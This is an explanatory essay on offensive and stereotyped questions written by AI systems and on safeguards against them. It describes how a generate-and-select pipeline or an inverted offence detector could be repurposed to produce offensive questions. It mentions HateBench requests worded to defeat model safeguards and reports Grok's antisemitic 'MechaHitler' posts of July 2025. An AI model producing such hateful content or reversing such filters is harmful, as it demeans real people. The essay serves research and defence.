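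The labels also contain mistakes, and a classifier that learned the labels perfectly would repeat them. Mediratta and Oswal list a harmless question about school grades, "Is GPA 2.56 less than GPA 2.59?", that the dataset marks as insincere. The dataset marks a question about why men break promises the very next day as sincere, although the question presupposes that they do.

In *SQuARe*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) collected 49,000 Korean questions that are sensitive but "not necessarily toxic", to study what a chatbot should say when a well-meaning user raises a difficult subject. The question-writing system was HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, which was given news headlines, listed keywords and wrote questions. Crowd workers then labelled the questions.

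Sensitive questions in SQuARe fall into three groups. Some ask for an opinion on a divisive issue, such as whether school meals should be free. Some concern a matter with a clear ethical norm, such as giving up a seat to an elderly passenger. Others ask for a prediction, such as whether to invest in Samsung. The researchers worry about careless answers to these questions, even though the questions themselves may be inoffensive.

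News editors often want divisive questions for their polls. Blocking every question that counts as sensitive in SQuARe would remove the free school meals question but probably let through "Which doctor does she work for?" That question asks for a fact, and the researchers filtered out factual questions before the crowd workers saw them.

Three workers judged each question, and the majority decided. Their agreement on whether a question was sensitive was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even people following the same instructions find it hard to agree on which questions are sensitive.

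### Does a suggestion only mirror what people ask?

A search company can object, with some justification, that it isn't responsible for any of this because its suggestions only reflect what people already ask. Potts complained that a Mail Online piece with the short title "Is Google making us RACIST?" reversed the argument she and Baker had made, which was that users may have made Google racist. A prejudiced question also doesn't always lead to a prejudiced answer. When Subtirelu followed the links for a suggested question about Black people's lips, many of the pages tried to answer it with evolutionary biology, and they often acknowledged that the question over-generalised. A few contained traces of white supremacist pseudo-science.

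But autocomplete also affects what people ask. Baker and Potts think that once a question is asked often enough to appear as a suggestion, more people click on it, which keeps it on the list. Hazen and colleagues add that a group can plant a suggestion by submitting the same search many times. According to DisinfoLab, Google also chooses suggestions based on each user's location, language and search history, not just popularity.

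Even if the list were a perfect record of past searches, showing it to other people would be a separate act that could be wrong in itself. A librarian does nothing wrong by hearing a racist question from one visitor, but would do wrong by recommending it to the next. Baker and Potts worry that people who already hold a stereotype may feel validated when they see it on a reputable page.

A German court said in May 2013 that Google must ensure its suggestions are not offensive or defamatory, according to a BBC report that Potts quotes. For *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular users of search engines. They largely held the platforms responsible for inappropriate suggestions and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. Twenty people can't represent all users, but their view is understandable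 because the suggestions appear in the company's own search box.

The mirror objection is even weaker for the systems that Yeh and colleagues and Suwono and colleagues built. These systems write new questions about particular photos or places, and quite possibly nobody has asked those questions before. The prejudice may come from people's writing in the training data, but the company can't say that it is only passing on a popular question.

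### Effects on readers

People who keep seeing stereotyped questions may come to believe the stereotypes, but none of the three sources cited here tested this. Jhaver, whose interviews were about moderation, states that repeated exposure tends to shift attitudes in the direction of the bias. Ha and colleagues cite a similar argument, that people absorb suggestions without meaning to. Cepollaro and Caponetto (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, compare subtle discriminatory speech to a toxin that builds up in the body, which explains how many questions that each seem minor could together cause harm.

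Baker and Potts were more cautious. They wrote that they could not generalise about effects on users, and they did not claim that people who see a stereotyped question will come to believe the stereotype. They thought some users might repeat a stereotype elsewhere without recognising it as one, but noted that readers can resist a text as well as accept it.

The studies of suggestions described here counted or interpreted the suggestions, and none compared readers' beliefs before and after seeing them. An experiment could randomly assign people to see either stereotyped or neutral questions over several weeks, and then compare the two groups' attitudes. It would also need to separate the effect of reading a question from the effect of answering it, because a system built to get replies prompts people to do both.

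A question can harm the person in the photo, whatever such an experiment finds. A doctor who posts a picture from work and sees "Which doctor does she work for?" underneath has reason to feel insulted, even if it changes no other reader's mind about women in medicine.

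## How the same method could be turned to offensive output on purpose

The method generates questions and then selects among them, and whoever runs it decides what to select for. A generator built to insult people could therefore share almost all its code with one built to draw friendly replies.

### Proposing and selecting

Let x be the input, such as a photo, and q a question that the generator might write about it. The generator writes q with probability p(q | x), and a score s(q) then influences whether the question survives. The chance of publishing q follows the rule

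P(q | x) ∝ p(q | x) × w(s(q))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and w is a weight that rises with the score. In the system that Suwono and colleagues built for drivers, the weight is 1 for any draft the engagement classifier accepts and 0 for the rest.

Nothing in the rule specifies what s rewards. Suppose that 1% of the drafts for the photo of the woman in the hospital corridor are "Which doctor does she work for?" and the rest are harmless. If the score makes that question fifty times less likely to survive than the others, it will be about 0.02% of what the system publishes. If someone reverses the score, so that the question is fifty times more likely to survive, it will be about a third. The generator is identical in both cases. (An engagement score can push in the same direction by accident, though probably much less strongly.)

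Selection only works on questions the generator drafts. If one draft in a million is offensive, a fifty-fold preference for offensive drafts raises their share of the output to only about one in 20,000. Getting mostly offensive output from such a generator would require changing what it drafts, which depends on the instructions, the examples the model learned from and, in some systems, a label for the intended audience.

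Stewart and Mihalcea's audience labels are a harmless example of the method. They collected about 270,000 posts from five Reddit forums and about 730,000 questions that readers asked in reply. They counted a reader as an expert if their rate of commenting on the subject was in the top quarter, and they also sorted readers by location and by how quickly they usually replied. The model receives the label as one extra marker next to the post.

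One post was about a five-year-old who got lost after a teacher failed to watch the children at recess. Without a label, the model wrote "What are your damages?" With the label for an American reader, it wrote a question about whether the school was private or a government agency. The label is arbitrary and gets its meaning from the training examples, so training with a label for a group that asks hostile questions would let someone use that label to produce hostile questions.

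However, these labels gave only weak control over the questions. Raters scored the labelled model's questions slightly lower for relevance than the unlabelled model's (3.35 against 3.68 out of 5). The labels helped mainly on posts where different groups asked very different questions, and even there the gain was small.

Training examples can have a much stronger effect. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, trained an existing language model on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for hateful and extremist content. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's style, including its racism and sexism. Kilcher then let it post on the board without revealing that it was a program.

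### Using an offence detector in reverse

Someone who wants offensive output can use the content classifiers that developers already build as a safeguard, and keep the high-scoring texts that a newspaper, for example, would discard. In *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022) acknowledge that a system like theirs, which identifies offensive statements, "can also select for them". They add that it might be possible to attack users on the subjects they are most sensitive about.

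Their research is about remarks that offend only by implication. In one example, someone mentions going to book clubs every week and is asked, "Some places with free food, right?" This could be small talk or a suggestion that the person is poor. Five existing detectors recognised about 90% of the explicit insults in their test but only about 11% of the implied ones. Anyone using those detectors to select offensive text would therefore have ended up with crude insults and few questions like the one about free food.

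As precautions against misuse, Zhang and colleagues left race, ethnicity and gender out of the dataset and limited it to 1,050 examples, which they considered enough to test a detector but too few to train an offensive system. They also argued that implied insults are hard to generate and so unlikely to appeal to people intent on misuse. Leaving out those categories still makes sense. The dataset's small size and the difficulty of generating implied insults seem less reassuring now than in 2022, because current models need fewer examples and are much better at working out what a remark implies.

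Publishing detectors still seems right, because they save a troll much less work than they save a newspaper. A newspaper has to catch nearly every offensive question among thousands, while a troll needs only a few and can pick them out by eye. A detector would be more useful to someone who wanted to produce offensive questions in bulk without anyone reading them first.

The same problem affects other research on hate. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) models how hateful posts spread on the social network Bluesky, to find ways to limit them. Its ethics statement concedes that such tools "could in principle be repurposed for amplification".

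The method can also serve a good aim. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a system that searches for questions that draw biased answers from other models, so that researchers can measure the bias. One model writes realistic questions in versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. The model under test answers each version three times, and a judge model compares the answers.

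The judge rates the strength of the bias from 1 to 5. It also rates whether the user's sex, race or religion was relevant to the question, whether the answers acknowledged the bias, and whether the model refused to answer for some groups. The system multiplies these ratings to get a single score and saves questions that reach 1.8 out of a possible 3.2. If the answers differ only because the model refused one group outright, the question can score at most 1.6, so it isn't saved. The system then rewrites weaker questions, tries new subjects and repeats the process.

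About 400 questions remained after human checks. In one, a company's co-founder asks for an email proposing a fair split of shares among three founders. Grok 4 suggested 40% for a male user and an equal third for a female one. More than 65% of the questions about sex got a biased answer from at least one of the nine models tested. We can infer little about everyday use from that figure, because the system had searched for questions that would produce such answers.

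The questions are polite because the score depends on the answers. If the score measured the offensiveness of the question instead, the same cycle of writing, scoring and rewriting would search for offensive questions. Expense would not be much of an obstacle, since the search cost about $150 for each of the three attributes. The impact statement by Staab and colleagues covers the benefits of their method but not this use.

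### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic messages. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok's posts described a user's Jewish surname as a sign of anti-white hatred and named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with such hatred. It also linked the surname to a woman in a screenshot who apparently had nothing to do with the account. Some users deliberately prompted it to go further.

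xAI apologised the following Saturday and blamed an update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. It had unexpectedly brought back some outdated instructions. To find out which ones mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes.

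xAI identified three lines as the cause, and Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduces them from the company's statement. They instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said the lines had caused Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

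An instruction to be engaging is harmless by itself, and question-writing products such as the WhatsApp chatbot in *WaLLM* use similar ones. Grok's instructions combined it with permission to offend and an order to match the tone of the conversation, which in some threads was already hateful.

xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reports. That is only half the story. The instructions made hateful replies more likely, but the model had to be capable of writing them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models are first trained on unfiltered text from the internet, and that the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it.

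It is less certain which instruction caused the offensive output. The evidence against the three lines xAI later blamed comes from the company's own tests. NPR pointed to a different line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July. On 9 July, Musk gave another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

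xAI stopped Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July, and X users soon found many of the posts gone. The company said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, and it later removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. It switched the account back on as it issued the apology, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Three days later xAI had to correct another fault, in a statement that Willison also quotes. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler".

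If xAI's account is right, the July update was a mistake rather than deliberate repurposing, although the users who goaded Grok wanted hateful replies. An incident two months earlier is closer to repurposing. Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which Gold reports the company attributed to a "rogue employee". By xAI's account, someone with access changed the chatbot's output without retraining the model.

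### What a published method adds

Anyone who wants racist questions can already ask a general language model for them or write them by hand. When researchers publish a question-writing method, the risk to weigh is therefore whatever it lets a misuser do that these alternatives don't.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. The definition excludes unintended harms, such as bias in machine translation. In a 2022 survey for the paper, researchers and practitioners rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse. Text generation averaged 3.8 out of 5, and task averages ranged from 2.7 for text mining to 4.3 for applications. Although 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse.

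Only 48 people completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe or North America, and it closed months before ChatGPT appeared. The ratings also measure how easily people could misuse a technique, not how much risk it adds. Even a technique that is very easy to misuse can give people only what they could already get elsewhere.

There is good evidence that a misuser refused by one model can get hateful text from another. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), one small general model that anyone can download wrote 1,253 hateful texts in response to 1,836 requests about 34 groups of people, while two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and the downloadable GPT-OSS, wrote none. Two-thirds of the requests included wording intended to defeat safeguards, so these results don't show how often the models produce hateful text in ordinary use. Another model, GPT-5-mini,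 labelled the texts. It agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 and more often labelled harmless text hateful than the reverse, so the count may be somewhat high.

The published question-writing systems are less practical to misuse than current general models. Someone trying to misuse Multi-VQG would have to assemble and retrain its components, and the resulting questions would be worse than those a current general model writes from the same photos.

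The counterargument is that a general model supplies offensive text, while an engagement method selects text that people will answer. A provocative question does more harm if hundreds of people reply, since the replies may spread it and many of them will accept its presupposition. A visual system can also automatically tailor questions to the individual photos of thousands of people. These questions would be more personal than a stock insult, and harder to screen out if the wording is polite.

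Some people have a financial reason to produce offensive output. Makhortykh and Kuznetsova (2026), in Digital Hate Review, describe AI-generated pictures of Nazi concentration camps that circulated in summer 2025. The people behind them apparently wanted to earn money from platforms' payment schemes. Someone with that motive needn't hate anyone, and would care more about the number of replies than the content.

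Other recent reports suggest plenty of demand for AI-made abuse. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* describes a rapid rise in such content on Meta's platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube. *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), warns that AI enables people to manipulate behaviour and make intimate images without consent, and that women in public roles face more sexualised attacks. Neither report shows that question-writing research contributed to this abuse.

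Convenience also matters, even when the ability is not new, because many people who would never set up an image model themselves will press a button on a large platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) that X's chatbot produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, after it gained a one-click feature for editing pictures. The Center extrapolated these figures from a sample.

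A paper that explains how to generate and rank questions probably adds little risk, because it gives a misuser little that a general model couldn't. A finished service that writes provocative questions for any photo and posts them would add much more, because it would do the work for the misuser. A score trained on the reactions of millions of real users would also add much more, since a general model doesn't come with one. The scores in the published systems are much cruder.

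This judgement is an inference from related cases. To test it directly, researchers could give one group of people a general model and another group the same model plus a published question-writing method, ask both groups for provocative questions, and have raters compare the results. The test would produce offensive questions, so the researchers would have to avoid releasing them.

If most of the ability to write offensive questions comes from the general model, its developer can do more to prevent misuse than researchers who publish a paper on question writing. Experts also tend to hold developers responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists rated who should address 24 kinds of AI risk, though not offensive questions in particular. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and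 to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and agreed especially closely on the developers' responsibility for addressing malicious use.

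## Safeguards in the data, the training and the writing of each question

A developer can try to prevent offensive questions by changing the training data, training the model further, or altering the probability of each word as the model writes. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, calls such measures inner regulation, and calls a final filter on the finished text outer regulation. Inner regulation is attractive because it can keep the model from writing offensive questions that someone would otherwise have to catch, but the developer has to decide in advance what the model should avoid.

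### Removing pages that contain listed words

Language models learn from far more web pages than anyone could read. The crudest way to filter those pages is with a blocklist, a list of banned words. A program deletes every page that contains any of them.

C4 is a large collection of English web text built to train T5, the language model that VL-T5 in Multi-VQG extends. Its makers removed pages that contained any word on a blocklist, which was first written to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with and without the blocklist. The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but it removed about 21% of the words because the removed pages were much longer than average. A long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

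Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Clusters of mostly sexual material held only 31% of the pages, and other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless.

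The researchers also estimated the dialect of each page, using a model built from tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Although these estimates describe a page's dialect and not its author, the gap is too large to dismiss.

This loss could make generated questions worse. A model trained on little ordinary writing about gay couples may be more likely to write a question about where the bride is when given a photo of two grooms.

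The blocklist also leaves in prejudice that people express politely. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 adapted to answer questions, on 294,000 short puzzles about pairs of people from 15 ethnic groups. One puzzle describes an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and ends with the question "Who was a bad driver?" Nothing in the puzzle supports either answer, but the model tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This difference remained in the text after the blocklist was applied, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove C4 caused the model's bias. They recommend against using blocklists on web data.

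Some later collections filter by web address instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked sites, plus a score for each address based on the suspicious words in it, weighted by severity. That should spare a medical page with one banned word in its text. But blocking whole sites also removes harmless text. For *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers set their cut-offs by hand to catch as much harmful material as possible, and they admit that their list includes many harmless sites.

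### Removing pages by score

A developer can also run a content classifier over the pages and delete those that score above a threshold. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared this with filtering by a word list by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on several versions of C4. They measured how much toxic text each model wrote and how well it could learn to recognise toxic text. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4. A lower threshold removes more pages.

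| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Reverse filter, removing the least toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The classifier looks like the better tool. At a threshold of 0.7 it reduced toxic output nearly as much as the word list did, while removing a third less text.

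Both methods also made the model worse at recognising toxic text. With the strictest filter, most of this loss came from hate speech that people had written to fool detectors, and the score on the hardest set of these examples fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The score barely changed on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The loss matters if a company wants the same model to check the questions it writes, because the company most needs help with the hard cases. The strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by 2.7% on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the model had less text to learn from.

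These scores mostly miss polite stereotypes, so a model with half the toxic output wouldn't necessarily write half as many stereotyped questions.

### Leaving some toxic text in

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising offence, it might also make the model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training small models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, the forum whose posts were used to train GPT-4chan. They had the models continue passages from ToxiGen and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

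Without any correction, 4chan text made the models worse. The model trained only on C4 scored 41.4, and the one whose training text was 10% 4chan scored 49.5, where higher is worse. After correction the order reversed. With an instruction to be respectful and avoid stereotypes, the C4-only model scored 32.1 and the 4chan model scored 29.1. With preference training, which rewards a model for choosing better answers over worse ones, they scored 38.9 and 27.5. The benefit generally peaked when 4chan made up around 10 to 15% of the training text, and then shrank.

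Li and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on few examples of toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. They suggest that more examples make the representation more distinct. In support, they found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal representations identified toxic text somewhat more accurately when the model had been trained with 4chan text.

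The models had only about a billion parameters and were trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is very small by current standards. The 10% figure therefore can't be relied on for a large model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure.

The result also doesn't justify leaving sexist questions in a collection like Multi-VQG. A model learns what language is like from general web text, which includes 4chan posts, but it learns what questions to write from the examples in Multi-VQG, so it will imitate the sexist ones along with the rest.

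### What annotators are told

People can check these smaller collections item by item. In *FOLLOWUPQG*, Meng, Cao and colleagues (2023) did this with follow-up questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each item consisted of an original question, an answer and a follow-up question. Two paid workers judged whether the follow-up was a real question, whether it was related to the original question and answer, and whether the item contained "racism, hate speech, sexual topics, offensive or rude comments".

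The researchers kept an item only if both workers approved it on all three criteria. Of about 10,000 items, 3,790 passed, although many of the others may have failed for being irrelevant rather than offensive. The workers' agreement beyond chance was 0.61 out of 1 on offensive content, 0.80 on whether the question was real and 0.92 on relatedness.

The guidelines' example of an inappropriate item is a follow-up question from someone who wants to understand how asexual people can lack sexual attraction, and who adds that they mean no harm. It counts as inappropriate because the topic is sexual. The question may be clumsy, but it is sincere, and filtering out items like it removes examples of curious questions about minorities, much as the C4 blocklist did on a larger scale.

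The guidelines' examples of racist, hateful and rude comments are all statements, such as "Women are not suitable for working in IT field." They don't help workers recognize a question that is offensive because of what it presupposes. Better guidelines would have workers check whether the question takes something demeaning for granted, and whether they would ask it about a person of another sex or race. This would add very little work, since the workers already read every question.

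### Training on pairs of questions

Preference training takes a model that can already write questions and trains it on pairs of questions in which a person or another model has marked one as better. For the photo of the woman in the hospital corridor, the better question might be "What do you think she's on her way to do?" and the worse one "Which doctor does she work for?"

The training program looks up how likely the model is to write each question, P(better) and P(worse), and calculates a penalty:

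penalty = −log [ P(better) / (P(better) + P(worse)) ]

If the model is twice as likely to write the worse question, the fraction is 1/3 and the penalty is 1.10. If it becomes nine times as likely to write the better one, the fraction is 0.9 and the penalty falls to 0.11. The program adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the penalty over thousands of pairs.

Developers use several variants of this method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares each question's probability with its value before training, so the penalty depends on how far the model has shifted towards the better question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses people's judgements to train a separate scoring model, then trains the question-writing model to get high scores from it.

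The trained model is less likely to write the worse kind of question, but Veale points out that in principle it still could. From the hospital pair alone, it might also wrongly learn to avoid the word "doctor" or questions about women's jobs. A developer could guard against this by including pairs in which a man is in the corridor, and pairs in which the better question is about a woman's work.

### A search box that can stay empty

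Sometimes the best output is no question. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LaD, a system that can return no suggestions. LaD suggests searches as people type on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It uses the user's first few characters and past searches to produce up to four suggestions.

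Wang and colleagues use "toxic" mostly for sexual, politically sensitive or misspelt text, not for sexism or racism. They wanted the system to suggest nothing when someone types a sexual phrase, but to suggest the correct title when someone merely misspells the title of a novel.

During training, LaD writes several suggestions, and a much larger classifier scores their quality. The training program sorts the suggestions by score and inserts a special reject marker at the point where the scores drop below a threshold. It then applies the same kind of penalty as in preference training, using the marker as a dividing line:

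penalty = −Σ log [ P(good) / (P(good) + P(reject)) ] − Σ log [ P(reject) / (P(reject) + P(bad)) ]

The first sum covers the suggestions above the marker, and the second covers those below it. LaD therefore learns to make good suggestions more likely than the marker and bad ones less likely.

In use, LaD ranks its suggestions and the marker together, and the app drops everything below the marker. If the correct title has a probability of 0.30, the marker 0.10 and a garbled title 0.05, the user sees only the correct title. If the marker ranks first, the user sees nothing. LaD runs without the large classifier at this stage, so it answers in 20 milliseconds, within the app's limit of 30.

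Wang and colleagues used 10,000 test cases to measure how often at least one of the four suggestions was toxic. They adjusted the rate upwards for systems that showed fewer suggestions, so that LaD couldn't improve its result just by withholding suggestions. The rate was 19.3% without the safeguard and 6.6% with it. It was 11.0% for a version of LaD trained with DPO, which tended to write irrelevant suggestions when the user's own text was toxic. A rival method that trains only on clean searches had a rate of 16.0%, so cleaning the data seems to have been the weaker approach for this task.

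The safeguard also reduced the share of cases in which LaD suggested the search the user wanted, from 31.7% to 29.4%. When the user's text was already toxic, the share fell from 13.6% to 4.2%, but the researchers wanted the system to withhold suggestions in those cases.

People also checked 3,000 suggestions from the live service. The share with some fault was 0.81 percentage points lower than with the existing system, and fewer misspellings accounted for the largest part of the drop. The share of pornographic suggestions fell by 0.21 points, or about six suggestions in 3,000, so chance could explain much of it. The checkers had no category for sexism or racism.

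In a 15-day test on randomly chosen users, LaD raised the click rate by 4.08% and the number of searches by 4.4%. The test can't isolate the safeguard's effect, because LaD also makes better use of people's search history and no group had the new generator without the safeguard. It does show that a company can add a safeguard and still increase its click rate.

The same design could work for questions about photos, with an offence classifier in place of Kuaishou's, but the system would learn that classifier's mistakes. If the classifier gives "Which doctor does she work for?" a good score, training will push that question above the marker. And if it gives bad scores to anything that mentions gay people, the system will learn to write nothing under the photo of the two grooms.

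### Changing the odds of each word

A language model writes one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. A developer can change those probabilities during writing without retraining the model. DExperts, a method from 2021, does this with two extra models. One, the expert, has learned from inoffensive text, and the other, the anti-expert, from toxic text. For each possible next word,

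new probability ∝ P(word) × [ P_expert(word) / P_anti(word) ]^α

Here P(word) is the main model's own probability, and α sets the strength. When α is 0, nothing changes.

Suppose the main model has written "Which" under the hospital photo and gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "ward" 0.4. The expert gives "doctor" half the probability that the anti-expert does, and "ward" one and a half times the probability. With α at 1, the products are 0.3 and 0.6, so the chance of "doctor" falls from 60% to 33%. With α at 2, it falls to 14%, and the model will most likely write a question about which ward she works on.

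These numbers assume that the anti-expert was trained on stereotyped questions. If it was trained only on insults, it will probably assign "doctor" about the same probability as the expert does, and the odds will hardly change. But it will assign a higher probability to the names of minority groups, because insults often contain them, so the method may steer the main model away from mentioning those groups. A question can then lose its connection to the photo. Running three models instead of one also takes more computation.

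Steering changes the model's internal activity as it writes, rather than adjusting words directly. Li and colleagues used simple classifiers to find the parts of the model whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activity of the top 30 parts in the harmless direction during writing. The table shows the toxicity scores and the side effect of steering, measured by how badly the model predicts ordinary web text (lower is better).

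| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Cost, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Cost, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

An increase from 2.60 to 2.88 means that the model typically gives the correct next word a probability about a quarter lower. An increase from 2.62 to 3.23 lowers that probability by almost half. A question-writing model damaged that much would probably write vaguer questions that fit the photo less well, though Li and colleagues didn't test this. Weak steering of the model whose training data included 4chan text led to less toxicity than strong steering of the model trained without it, and did far less harm to next-word prediction.

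Results also depend on the model. *UniDetox* (2025) compares several methods on older open models and finds that DExperts did poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on others. Adding a safety instruction before the input had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B, failed on the other models and made the output much less varied. Current models follow instructions far better than these did, but a developer should still test any such method on the model that will write the questions.

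*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the input after the model has converted it into numbers. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it can work with a ready-made model. But a developer needs access to the converted input, just as DExperts needs the word probabilities. Someone who rents a model over the internet often gets neither and may have to rely on instructions to the model.

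All the methods in this group have trouble with questions that are offensive only as a whole. For example, whether "Where did you get the costume?" is insulting depends on the photo, which an expert and anti-expert that only read text can't take into account.

### Inherited bias and retraining

Each of these safeguards can reduce inherited bias, but preference training seems best suited to preventing stereotyped questions. Developers can pair questions that share a topic and tone but differ in what they presuppose, so that the training targets the presupposition itself. Filters and anti-experts mostly pick up hostile language. This judgement is based on how the methods work, because none of the experiments described here counted sexist or racist questions.

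Repurposing is harder to prevent. Anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out steering, because it isn't part of the model. Preference training changes the model itself, but further training can weaken the safeguards it adds.

Data filtering should last longer than safeguards added after training, because a model can't fall back on something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that this holds for some specialist knowledge. When they removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data, the model resisted attempts to retrain it far better than models with safeguards added later. But when they tested models from another project that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, these were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models.

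O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what the filter removes. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or sexist. The idea that women are nervous drivers appears in many kinds of ordinary writing, and anyone retraining a model could easily supply it again.

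## How a content classifier screens finished questions

Steering and preference training make offensive questions less likely, but a model can still write one. Post-hoc screening checks each question after the model writes it and before anyone sees it, usually with a content classifier. The classifier needs only the finished text, so it works even with a generator that the developer rents over the internet and can't alter.

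### From a question to a decision

Every classifier of this kind gives the question a score, and *Shieldstral* (2026) explains one simple way to calculate it. The paper describes a small language model that receives an instruction, a yes-or-no query and the text to check. For a question generator, the query might be "Does this text demean someone because of their sex?" The program ignores every possible reply except "yes" and "no" and compares their probabilities:

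score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose the text is "Which doctor does she work for?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.24 and "no" 0.56. The score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.3. This is below Shieldstral's threshold of 0.5, so the question passes.

A more specific query, such as whether the text assumes a stereotype about women is true, might produce a much higher score for the same question. The training data also paired texts with strict, moderate or lenient instructions, so a developer can make the classifier more cautious by instructing it in plain words or by lowering the threshold.

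Other classifiers return several scores. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and adds an overall flag. Sexism and racism come mainly under "hate" and "harassment". Those two scores are based on text only, so the service can't use the photo to judge a question like "Where did you get the costume?"

A developer then has to decide what the program does with a high-scoring question. OpenAI advises developers to use its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block. The program could drop the question, have the generator write another or send it to a person for review. Dropping is easy for a product like OPPO's assistant, which writes more suggestions than it shows. A service that needs one question under every photo has to generate a replacement, which takes time and gives the generator another chance to write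 something offensive that the classifier misses. It could limit the number of attempts and then use a stock question.

Offensive questions can also reach users when the check fails or finishes too late. OpenAI's service sometimes returns an error instead of scores, and a program that treats a missing score as a pass will publish unchecked questions. The scores also arrive only after the whole text is finished, so if an app displays a question word by word as the model writes it, the user will have read it before the check is complete.

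### Dedicated classifiers and the end of Perspective

A dedicated classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled. It is not given the policy behind those labels and has to infer it from the examples (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain them when the policy changes.

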